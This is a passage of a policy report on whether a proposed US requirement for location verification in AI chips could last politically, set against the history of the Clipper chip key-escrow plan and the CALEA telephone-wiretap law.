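# Can mandated monitoring in AI chips last? The record of government-required features in communications devices

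## What a built-in monitoring mandate is, and what it means for one to last

A monitoring mandate is a legal requirement to build into a product a feature that lets the state, or someone reporting to it, observe, locate or restrict the product's use. Since the early 1990s governments have sought such features in telephones, telephone networks, television sets and other devices. Some of these mandates have lasted for decades, while others collapsed within a few years. The US Congress is now considering one for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to show that advanced AI chips have not ended up in countries such as China without permission. As of 6 December 2026 it was not law, but supporters were trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence bill. On 3 December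 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a slate of chip measures that committee members want in that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### AI chips and the companies that design them

An AI chip is a processor designed to do enormous numbers of calculations in parallel, which is what training and running an AI model requires. The best-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Leading AI projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips, linked in data centres.

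Few companies can design a competitive AI chip. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that designers such as Nvidia and AMD have tens of thousands of employees and that a cutting-edge design takes a year or longer. A newcomer with a good design would still need a manufacturer. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and three companies make most of the specialised memory that goes into them. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90 per cent of the world's supply of that memory, by value, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor.

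By the end of 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips. Nvidia accounted for half of the units and about two thirds of the computing capacity in use. Huawei, the main designer outside the United States, relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US controls cut back its access to TSMC. It supplied roughly 6 per cent of chips in 2025. A law that binds four American companies therefore reaches most of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia's share also gives it unusual weight in any argument over the law.

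### What export controls do, and why officials want to know where chips go

Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before certain goods leave the country or change hands abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of a defence bill. The controls have covered advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. Part of the concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), is that such chips could add to the advanced computing and military capabilities of US adversaries.

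The rules on which chip sales are permitted have changed often. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened them in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and partly relaxed them later that year. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government. The rule that followed in January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of that class. Under its conditions, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received, an independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance before export, and the buyer must screen its own customers.

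BIS tightened its export controls again on 16 November 2026. The new rule requires licences for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher than normal risk of chips being sent on elsewhere, and gives companies 90 days to comply, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule also limits sales to foreign data centres. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the controls by renting computing power in third countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

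A licence governs a sale, and the chip can move afterwards. Diversion means moving an exported chip to a buyer or country that US rules do not allow it to reach. The trade makes this easy. Most of the chips never pass through the United States, because their American designers have them made abroad, and a chip may go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before anyone switches it on. Each of those transactions is an opportunity for smugglers, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

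The amount of diversion is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found indictments and investigative reports that together point to nearly 300,000 diverted "H100-equivalents" (computing power expressed as a number of H100 chips) by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimated a true total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The lower figure rests on documented cases and the rest on modelling, so the lower bound is much more reliable than the upper. Trade statistics provide a rough cross-check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls consistent with smuggling. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said in spring 2025 that there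 was "no evidence" of diversion, as The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported, but that position is no longer tenable. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a study Feldgoise co-wrote in September 2026, says diversion to China is indisputable and only its volume is unknown.

BIS looks for diverted chips with trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad. These methods catch smugglers, but they don't give the agency a general picture of where chips are. "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting," Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its products after sale. If chips could prove roughly where they were, investigators could set aside the many in the right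 country and look at the others. They still would not know who was using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is why BIS needed a separate rule on remote access in November.

### Three kinds of built-in feature

Features that serve the state differ in what they give it, and the differences matter a great deal to how people react.

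Some features give access to content, such as the words of a call, the text of a message or the data on a device. The Clipper chip of 1993, for example, was an encryption chip for telephones. The US government would have been able to obtain its keys to listen to calls.

Others report location or identity. A phone does this when it tells an emergency operator where the caller is. An AI chip would do it by answering a signal from a trusted server, because the delay in the answer shows roughly the farthest away the chip can be. The server's operator learns that a certain device is in a certain region, but not what the device is doing.

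A third group controls whether a chip can be used. In 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, proposed that AI chips should not start up unless they are properly licensed under the export rules. This group also includes kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act rely heavily on the distinction between location and content. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that software for checking location would not let anyone see which models a chip is training or what data it is processing. That describes the function correctly, but it is harder to say whether the boundary would hold over time. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* treats location checks as useful in their own right, but it also anticipates that regulators could one day remotely lock or throttle chips found in restricted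 places. Knowing where a chip is does not require any power over it, but anyone with that power would first want to know the chip's location, and a foreign buyer may judge a feature by what it could become.

Chips can be tracked without a built-in monitoring mandate. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) describes how US authorities hid tracking devices in selected shipments of AI servers, and Google reportedly tracks the location of the chips in its own data centres. No law required the maker to change the product in either case. A version of the Chip Security Act that exporters could satisfy with site inspections alone would not be a built-in mandate either, because it would require monitoring without requiring a built-in feature.

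### Four tests of durability, and five outcomes

A mandate must meet four conditions to be politically durable. Someone with the authority to bind the product's makers has to adopt it. It has to stay in force through changes of government, lawsuits and lobbying. Officials, or whoever else the feature is meant for, have to use it. And it has to still provide what it was meant to provide after exemptions, amendments and changes in technology.

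These do not always occur together, as the export rules for chips show. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. Four months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the new obligations, so the rule was adopted but not used. An older requirement, from November 2023, survived the change. It requires sellers to get a licence to supply companies with headquarters in China, wherever those companies operate. But it came into so much doubt that BIS had to confirm it in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The licence requirement for selling the H200 to China also remains in force, but it has lost part of its substance, because BIS now weighs applications that it would once have presumed to refuse.

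A mandate, or a plan for one, can end up in one of five positions:

- Withdrawn: the government gives up the plan before it binds makers.
- Reversed by its maker or regulator: the company that built the feature removes it or turns it off, or the agency that wrote the requirement repeals it.
- Struck down in court: judges find that the agency had no power to impose it, or that it breaches a higher law.
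- In force but little used: the law stands and the products comply, but hardly anyone uses the feature.
- In force and used.

Only a mandate in the last position can pass all four tests, and even then it may have lost some of its substance. A mandate that is in force but little used is easy to mistake for a success. It may have survived because it required so little that nobody bothered to fight it. Positions also change, sometimes after many years, so any outcome is true only as of a particular date.

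### Three sources of pressure

Makers are one of three usual sources of opposition to monitoring mandates, because they pay for the feature and are blamed if it fails. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is one lawmaker's recollection, with nothing in writing and no confirmation from Nvidia, but it is a reason to treat both sides' public claims about feasibility with some care.

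Objections in foreign markets are different because a customer abroad gains nothing from a product that reports to the US government, and may buy another if one exists. Nvidia's sales in China were $17 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, 13 per cent of its total. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese-made chips had passed half of the Chinese market by July 2026, although Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. As the alternatives improve, companies subject to a mandate can lose more sales because of it.

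Security critics object to the feature itself. Engineers argue that thieves and hostile governments can also attack any mechanism built for authorised officials. They often call such a mechanism a backdoor, meaning a way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. Supporters and critics usually disagree about whether a particular mandate creates one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for instance, denies that location checks would create a backdoor.

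### Why compare chips with telephones

AI chips have no record of their own to study, so communications devices are the natural comparison. Governments have also asked the makers of these devices to add a function that the state wants and the customer did not order to a commercial product sold around the world. The same three pressures applied, and enough time has passed to see how the arguments ended.

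The comparison between AI chips and phones is weakest on privacy. Plans to monitor phones can alarm millions of people because phones carry their owners' private conversations. AI chips sit in data centres, and although they process what people type into chatbots, location checks do not give access to that material. Public anger is therefore likely to matter less for chips than it did for phones, though a mandate for access to content would raise many of the same objections.

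The buyers are also different. A leading AI project needs tens of thousands of chips, so a few large companies matter more than consumers do. This makes inspection and record-keeping more practical than they would be for handsets. But each of these companies has lawyers, engineers and access to ministers, and losing a few of them as customers can hurt a supplier badly.

Finally, the equipment ages quickly. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. If a mandate applied only to new designs, chips without the feature would no longer be used for the most advanced work after about four years, though many would remain in use elsewhere. Opponents would also get a new chance to contest the feature with each generation of chips.

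## The Clipper chip, 1993–1996

The White House announced the Clipper chip for encrypted telephones in April 1993, and within three years the plan had failed. Nvidia has since cited it as a warning against monitoring features in AI chips. No law required anyone to build the chip into a product or to buy it, so Clipper was not strictly a monitoring mandate. The government hoped that its own purchases and its control over exports would make the chip the usual choice.

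### Where the plan came from

The plan began with a commercial product. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Matt Blaze (2011) recalls that in 1992, when he was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, the company announced a device that plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base and encrypted calls to anyone with the same device. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published cipher that the government had approved, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly designed an alternative based on technology it had been developing for several years. AT&T agreed to put the government's chip in its device and recalled the original model. In return, the government promised to buy a significant number of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each.

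Clinton administration officials said they had seen three options, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies. They could do nothing and risk losing the ability to wiretap, or promote weak encryption, which would leave businesses and individuals exposed. They chose the third option, which was to promote strong encryption and keep a copy of the keys in escrow, meaning with a third party that would release them only under set conditions.

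The government argued that the Clipper chip would give the public better protection than it had and take nothing away from the police. Most telephone calls in 1993 were unencrypted, so a Clipper telephone would protect its owner against every eavesdropper except an authorised one. The White House promised in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) that the chip would give law enforcement "no new authorities" to listen to private conversations, since agents would still need the same legal permission for a wiretap. Officials accepted that careful criminals would use something else, but they wanted to be able to keep listening to careless ones, who use whatever is at hand and whose calls police could not understand if every telephone came with unbreakable encryption.

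Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University computer scientist who reviewed the cipher for the government, was the scheme's best-known academic defender. In a 1994 article excerpted by Elon University, she argued that the risk of anyone stealing or misusing the keys would be negligible because the safeguards resembled those for some of the country's most sensitive information.

### How the chip gave the government access

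Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number, the key, and anyone who has the key can unscramble it. Two Clipper telephones agreed on a new key, the session key, at the start of each call. The chip then scrambled the call with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and classified. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for DES. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so Skipjack had about 17 million times as many keys for an eavesdropper to try as DES did.

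The NSA kept Skipjack secret both to keep a good cipher from foreign governments and to prevent anyone from building a telephone that used it without the escrow feature. The cipher had to be in a tamper-resistant chip because engineers can take software apart and see how it works.

*Key Escrowing Today*, a 1994 article by Denning and Smid, the official who managed the escrow programme, describes how the government obtained its copy of the keys. In a secure facility, a company called Mykotronx programmed each chip with a serial number and its own permanent 80-bit key, called the unit key. At the same time, the company's equipment split the unit key into two 80-bit components. Anyone with both components could recover the unit key by comparing them bit by bit, writing a 1 where they differed and a 0 where they matched. One component alone revealed nothing about the unit key, because every possible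 key remained equally likely.

Each component went to a different escrow agent. One agent was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and the other was a division of the Treasury Department. Officers from both had to attend the programming. They took the encrypted components away on floppy disks and kept them in safes.

The unit key did not encrypt calls. It protected a copy of the session key, which the chip sent along with every call in a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The field had three parts:

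- the session key, encrypted with the unit key (80 bits);
- the chip's serial number (32 bits);
- a checksum, which let the receiving chip check that the field was intact (16 bits).

The chip encrypted the whole field again with a "family key" shared by every Clipper chip. The receiving chip decrypted the call only after accepting the field.

To listen to a Clipper call, investigators had to go through the following steps:

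1. They obtained legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order, and intercepted the call. A special decryption machine used the family key to open the access field and read the serial number.
2. They gave the serial number to both escrow agents and certified their legal authority. A government attorney confirmed that the wiretap was authorised.
3. Officers from each escrow agent brought their component to the investigators and loaded it into the machine.
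4. The machine combined the components into the unit key, used that to recover the session key, and decrypted the call. Both sides of a conversation used the same session key, so one telephone's unit key was enough.
5. By the time the authority for the wiretap expired, the investigators had to erase the unit key and send the escrow agents confirmation.

The last step mattered because a chip kept the same unit key for life. Anyone who retained the key could decrypt every later call from that telephone, and any earlier call that someone had recorded. The government planned to make the machine delete keys automatically but had not added this function by early 1996, according to the National Research Council. As of September 1994, the escrow agents had never released a key for a real investigation.

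### A voluntary standard with no statute behind it

President Clinton signed a directive on 15 April 1993, the day before the announcement, and ordered a broader review of encryption policy. When that review ended in February 1994, the Commerce Secretary approved the technology as Federal Information Processing Standard 185. Such standards are technical specifications for federal agencies to use when they buy equipment, but agencies did not have to follow this one. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) describes use of the devices as "totally voluntary" and says that businesses and citizens could ignore the standard. In practice, the standard let an agency specify escrowed encryption in a purchase without first getting a waiver from the rule requiring DES.

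The president could not have gone much further without Congress. In October 1994 the Congressional Research Service advised that the government would need legislation to require the chip outside federal computer systems. Congress passed a law that year to keep telephone networks open to wiretaps, but it did not pass one requiring Clipper.

The administration could still promote the chip through purchasing and export policy. The directive required the Attorney General to buy encryption devices with money from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets, according to the White House's *Presidential Decision Directives* (1993). The administration spoke of buying several thousand units. NIST expected the escrow system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Agencies could also require the chip in telephones that their contractors used for government business.

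The chance to export was a larger incentive. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. In 1993 the White House offered case-by-case licences for American companies that wanted to use Clipper devices in their own foreign offices. By September 1994, according to Denning and Smid, makers could export escrowed products to most customers after an initial review. A manufacturer that wanted to sell one strongly encrypted product at home and abroad therefore had a reason to choose escrow, if foreign customers would buy it.

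The voluntary form also left people with less protection against abuse. Only Congress could create specific penalties for an official who released a key improperly, and it had not done so. Under the Justice Department's procedures, a defendant could not get evidence excluded on the ground that officials had broken those procedures. Critics also doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary. When asked in April 1993 whether it might restrict other kinds of encryption, the White House called this "a fundamental policy question" for its review. It later said it would not propose a law restricting them, but the National Research Council pointed out that no administration can bind the next one.

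### Who objected, and how many

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, responded on the day of the announcement. It welcomed the policy review but complained that the administration had decided one of the most important issues before allowing any public comment (EFF 1993).

When NIST did ask for comments, 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals responded. Nearly all the industry organisations and individuals opposed the standard. NIST counted their objections as follows.

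| Objection | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail about the escrow system | 19 | 213 |
| The cipher is secret | 15 | 193 |
| The system may infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| Adoption should wait for a decision on wider policy | 8 | 181 |
| US companies will become less competitive abroad | 8 | 28 |
| No guarantee against a later ban on other encryption | 5 | 200 |
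| Criminals are unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 |

An EFF campaign strongly influenced the figures for individuals. The EFF collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, most of which repeated its points. The industry figures are a better guide to what informed opponents thought. Companies complained about missing details and the secret cipher roughly twice as often as about lost sales abroad. Within the government, seven federal organisations shared the concern about missing details, and one declined to support the standard because of the cost of replacing or modifying its equipment.

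The Commerce Department approved the standard anyway. Shortly before it did, more than three dozen cryptographers, security specialists and privacy experts wrote to President Clinton urging him to abandon the plan, Banisar (1994) reported in *Crypto Experts Oppose Clipper*. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a campaign group, coordinated the letter and then opened a petition on the internet. More than 47,000 people had signed the petition by the time it reached the White House that spring. In *Clipper Petition Delivered to White House* (1994), CPSR called it the largest electronic petition to date.

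Opposition to Clipper extended beyond people who were online in 1994. In a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans (Time, 1994), two-thirds said protecting the privacy of telephone calls mattered more than preserving the police's ability to wiretap. Eighty per cent said they opposed Clipper after the pollsters described it. CPSR overstated this result by reporting that 80 per cent of the American public opposed the chip. Some respondents may have been hearing of Clipper for the first time, so their answers would depend on how the pollsters described it. The two-thirds figure is stronger evidence because people could answer that question without knowing about the chip.

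Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont held a hearing in May 1994. In testimony excerpted by Elon University, he doubted that any sophisticated criminal or terrorist group would choose "the one code endorsed by the U.S. Government" and noted that many other encryption methods were for sale. He also warned against making it harder for American companies to sell technology overseas.

### A flaw, a retreat and few sales

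That spring Blaze found that the check in the access field was too short to guarantee that government access would work. The *New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued on 2 June, replied that the finding did not weaken the protection for users and would be of little use in live telephone calls. NIST said the designers had known that a determined user could nullify the access feature and had accepted this as a trade-off. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid government access would find it simpler to use a device without escrow. This was a fair answer to Blaze, but it supported the argument by Leahy and others that criminals would avoid escrowed devices.

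On 20 July 1994, when the standard was less than six months old, Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, offering to work with industry on a different system. The new system could run in software, would not depend on a classified cipher, and would let private companies hold the keys. These changes addressed three of the features that critics disliked most. The administration continued to support escrow and spent the following years promoting successors under the name "key recovery".

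Sales of the original Clipper chip were small. CPSR (1994) estimated in February 1994 that the government had ordered 10,000 chips and that purchases would reach 70,000 that year. The National Research Council reported that AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone devices by early 1996, but that figure covers four models, two of which did not contain the Clipper chip. The model that relied on Clipper alone sold mainly to US government customers. AT&T did not conceal the chip, but its product literature did not feature it, so buyers had to know enough to ask about it. According to Blaze, no other company produced a full product based on the system.

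In its 1996 report, the National Research Council accepted that escrow could be useful in some settings but criticized the government's approach. Officials had consulted little with industry or academic experts while developing the plan, had not worked out how it would operate internationally, and had adopted the standard despite near-unanimous condemnation. The council thought this had tainted the whole idea of escrow and made calm discussion of it difficult. It also concluded that using arms control laws to regulate encryption "is not adequate" for the security needs of an information society, as Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* reported.

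The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, when the escrow scheme that its secrecy had protected no longer existed. The standard remained formally valid for more than 21 years, until 19 October 2015, according to the record for NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). Even so, Clipper was one of the plans that governments withdrew before they applied to any manufacturer.

### Why Clipper failed

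The technical flaw, though the most dramatic explanation for Clipper's failure, is probably the weakest. Almost all of the opposition, including the comments, the experts' letter, the petition and the poll, came before the news of Blaze's finding. The flaw threatened the government's access but not buyers' privacy, so it gave buyers no new reason to avoid the chip. It did weaken the argument that the scheme's value to the police justified its cost, and it may have hastened Gore's letter seven weeks later. Blaze himself thinks key escrow would have been unlikely to succeed even with a more robust design.

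Keeping the Skipjack cipher secret did more damage. The government tried to compensate by letting five outside experts examine it, and they found no significant risk of a hidden weakness. (As far as anyone knew in 2011, they were right. Blaze wrote that year that Skipjack, by then published, was the only cipher of its kind the NSA had ever released.) But the reviewers had limited time and could not vouch for every chip on sale. Customers can check a product that uses a published cipher by running test data through it and comparing the output with the correct result. Clipper customers could not do this, so they had to trust the government and its contractor. The secrecy that made escrow hard to remove also ruled out cheap software versions, which made the product even harder to sell.

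Distrust of the people holding the keys was a separate problem. The government split each key between two agencies to reassure the public, but both agencies answered to the president. The National Research Council noted that the Treasury had a conflict of interest because it could conduct some wiretaps itself, and that past White House staff had tried to use the tax authorities against political enemies. Supporters could reply that voters can remove a government that abuses its power, whereas a private company might cut corners or fall under criminal control. Courts could have held the keys instead, but judges would then have had to rule on misconduct within their own branch.

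Later key recovery plans dropped Clipper's secret cipher and allowed private escrow agents, but they failed too. This suggests that Clipper's failure had a more basic cause than secrecy or government escrow, though the comparison is imperfect because the later plans had drawbacks of their own, including limits on key length.

The most likely explanation is that escrow gave the buyer nothing. A company that encrypts its files may want a spare key in case an employee loses the original, and several firms were already selling products for this purpose. Clipper's owners could not get their keys back from the escrow agents, and would rarely have needed to, because a telephone call leaves no file to unlock. The strong cipher was a real benefit over an ordinary telephone, but escrow only added a risk that the same telephone without it would not have had. Foreign buyers had even less reason to accept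 this, since another country's government would hold the keys.

Free alternatives made that comparison easy, although they were not exact substitutes. PGP, an encryption program that anyone could download, protected messages and files but did not work with an ordinary telephone. It showed, however, that strong encryption no longer required special equipment. A stronger form of DES, which applied the cipher three times, was also public. Because Clipper was voluntary, these alternatives remained legal in the United States, and the scheme could succeed only if people preferred it. The government could have asked Congress to ban the alternatives, but most of the public disliked the Clipper plan when they heard about it, which made it a poor basis for such a law.

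The sales figures support this explanation less firmly than they seem to, because the same small total included AT&T's models without Clipper. Few people wanted to spend that much on encrypting their calls, with or without escrow. The chip cost only about $10 in bulk by 1996, so it cannot account for much of the price. The government had tied its policy to a product with a tiny market, and would probably have had few telephones to listen to even if nobody had objected.

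## The wiretap law for telephone networks, 1994–2006

Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA) in October 1994, while the Clipper chip was failing. The law requires telephone companies to build networks that the authorities can tap with a legal order, which is known as lawful intercept. Like Clipper, it was meant to keep wiretaps working as telephones changed, but it was compulsory, and courts could fine companies that did not comply. It is still in force more than thirty years later. It also covers broadband internet access, although the congressional committee behind it wrote in 1994 that internet service providers were exempt.

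### Why the FBI wanted a law

Police once tapped a telephone by finding the copper wire that ran into the caller's home. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that a telephone company did not have to help the FBI with a tap, and Congress quickly changed the law so that judges could order such help. It was still unclear whether companies also had to design their networks so that taps would work. This question became pressing after the Bell telephone monopoly was broken up, as competing companies introduced mobile phones, digital lines and services such as call forwarding. A forwarded call, for example, might never reach the wire that police were tapping.

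In March 1994 Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, told Congress of 91 cases in which technology had stopped agencies from carrying out an authorised tap in full. Some people still doubted there was a problem, so the FBI asked the agencies again and raised the count to 183. *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, attributes 54 of these cases to mobile networks that lacked the capacity for the tap, and 33 to the inability of police to capture the sound and the suspect's dialled digits at the same time.

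The FBI had collected the cases itself and kept the details confidential, so on their own they would have been weak evidence. But the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had interviewed telephone companies and equipment makers and found real difficulties. In August the telephone companies' chief spokesman conceded that some new services would probably make wiretaps harder, and the argument after that was mainly about terms.

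### What carriers must be able to do

The law applies to "telecommunications carriers", meaning companies that carry calls and other communications for the public. A carrier must be able to:

- isolate one customer's communications so that the government can intercept them without picking up anyone else's;
- isolate "call-identifying information", such as the numbers a customer dials, if it is reasonably available;
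- deliver both in a format that the government can transmit to a place away from the carrier's premises;
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other customers' privacy and the secrecy of the tap.

The authority to tap a phone comes from older laws, not from CALEA. Those laws set different standards for listening to a call and for collecting the numbers a suspect dials. To listen, investigators need a warrant. A judge must find probable cause to believe that someone is committing one of a list of crimes, and must also find that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. To collect the numbers, investigators need only a "pen register" order, for which an officer certifies that the information is relevant to a current investigation.

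An intercept then goes through these steps:

1. Investigators obtain the order and present it to the carrier.
2. An employee of the carrier activates the intercept at the switch, the machine that routes calls. Police may not turn it on remotely.
3. The carrier's equipment isolates either the suspect's communications or only the call-identifying information, depending on the order.
4. The carrier passes the material to the agency, which brings it to its own monitoring site over lines that it has leased.
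5. The agency works out whether it has received voice, fax or data and converts it into a usable form.

The employee's role in the second step means that someone outside the government handles every order, whereas both of Clipper's escrow agents were part of the government.

### The concessions that got it through Congress

The bill that passed dropped two provisions from earlier versions of the proposal. One covered every provider of electronic communications, which the committee said meant every business and institution in the country. The other would have kept services off the market if police could not tap them.

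The law gave the police no power to require a particular design or to forbid a new feature. Industry bodies would write the technical standards, and a carrier that followed a published standard would count as compliant, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. Anyone who thought a standard was inadequate, including campaign groups, could ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, to write a better one. A court could enforce the law only if compliance was reasonably achievable with available technology and the police had no other reasonable way to intercept the communications.

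The law exempted "information services", which the committee said included email, online services such as America Online, and internet service providers. It also exempted private networks, such as those that connect cash machines. Investigators with a court order could still tap any of these, but their owners did not have to design them for tapping.

Under CALEA, a carrier had to decrypt a message only if it had supplied the encryption and had the information needed to decrypt it. The committee said the bill did not address Clipper and was not a step towards limits on encryption. Legislators could therefore vote for CALEA without defending key escrow.

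Congress also authorised $500 million to modify equipment carriers had installed by the start of 1995. Carriers would normally pay to make newer equipment comply. If a carrier requested funding for a modification and the government did not pay, the old equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it. Carriers had four years to comply.

Privacy groups also gained protections. Investigators now needed a court order to find out whom a person was emailing, rather than a subpoena they could issue themselves. They could not use a pen register order to learn a customer's location beyond what the telephone number revealed. Freeh testified that police would get the same access as before, and the committee wrote that it intended the requirements to be "both a floor and a ceiling".

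### The FBI's punch list

These concessions left open what access the police had had in the past, and the two sides argued about it for eight years. The FBI expected industry to agree on a standard within a year, but by March 1997 the standard was 16 months overdue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. The FBI tried to speed up the process by issuing its own plan, but companies and privacy groups objected that it went beyond what Congress had approved. The companies also disputed the FBI's capacity estimates, which they said would force them to prepare for thousands of simultaneous taps.

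In December 1997 the Telecommunications Industry Association, which represents equipment makers, adopted a standard over the objections of law enforcement. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, thought the standard went too far. It objected to giving police the location of the antenna that a mobile phone used at the start and end of each call, and to a rule on packet data. Packet data travels in small bundles that each carry an address and part of the message, so police entitled only to the address might receive the message too. The FBI and the Justice Department thought the standard required too little, and asked the FCC to add nine capabilities, which became known as the punch list.

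The FCC (1999) kept both features that the privacy group disliked and added six of the nine the FBI had requested. The table shows the revenue that five manufacturers expected from each capability, as listed in *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

| Capability | Expected revenue ($ million) | FCC decision, 1999 | Court ruling, 2000 |
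|---|---|---|---|
| Digits dialled after a call connects | 121 | Added | Struck down |
| Who joins, leaves or is on hold in a conference call | 64 | Added | Struck down |
| Signals from the network, such as a busy tone | 57 | Added | Struck down |
| The suspect's use of features such as call waiting | 35 | Added | Struck down |
| Content of conference calls the suspect sets up | 37 | Added | Not challenged |
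| Timing information to match call data with content | 20 | Added | Not challenged |
| Feature status messages | 40 | Refused | – |
| Surveillance status messages | 37 | Refused | – |
| Continuity check tones | 3 | Refused | – |

The most expensive item, which was also the most intrusive, covered digits dialed after a call connects. People dial these digits to reach another number through a calling card, but also to enter bank account numbers, voicemail passwords or prescription numbers. The FCC's order would have required carriers to be able to give all of these digits to police who had only a pen register order.

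Industry associations and privacy groups challenged the order together. In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down four of the six additions. The FCC had not explained how a busy tone or a caller on hold could count as the "origin" or "termination" of a call. It also had not found any fault in the industry's definitions of those words, although Congress had given industry the first chance to write the standard.

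The judges also criticised the FCC's treatment of cost and privacy. The FCC had called the cost of each item "not so exorbitant" without explaining what cost would be exorbitant. The judges said the punch list would raise the cost of the industry standard by more than 45 per cent, but that figure counts all nine items, and the six that the FCC adopted would have raised it by about 36 per cent. On privacy, the FCC's lawyer told the court that the agency had done "a little bit of hand wringing and worrying". The judges replied that this was no substitute for reasoned decision-making.

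The judges upheld the antenna-location and packet-data requirements. A landline number had generally told police where the telephone was, so the FCC could reasonably treat the antenna's location as the mobile equivalent. The Justice Department also accepted that police would need more than a pen register order to get that location. On packet data, the judges said carriers did not have to give the content of messages to police who lacked the authority to receive it.

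The ruling only delayed the four requirements, though it had looked like a major victory for privacy. Sobel (2001), one of the privacy groups' lawyers in the case, described it in *Privacy and Law Enforcement in the Digital Age* as a finding that the FCC had exceeded its authority. But the court had left the FCC free to try again with better reasons, and in April 2002 the FCC restored all four capabilities. In its explanation, published in the Federal Register (2002), it defined "origin" and "termination" as parties or places rather than telephone numbers. It argued that the cost to carriers was acceptable partly because the government was already paying manufacturers for the software. It also noted that Congress had widened the legal definition of a pen register in the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001.

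### Missed deadlines

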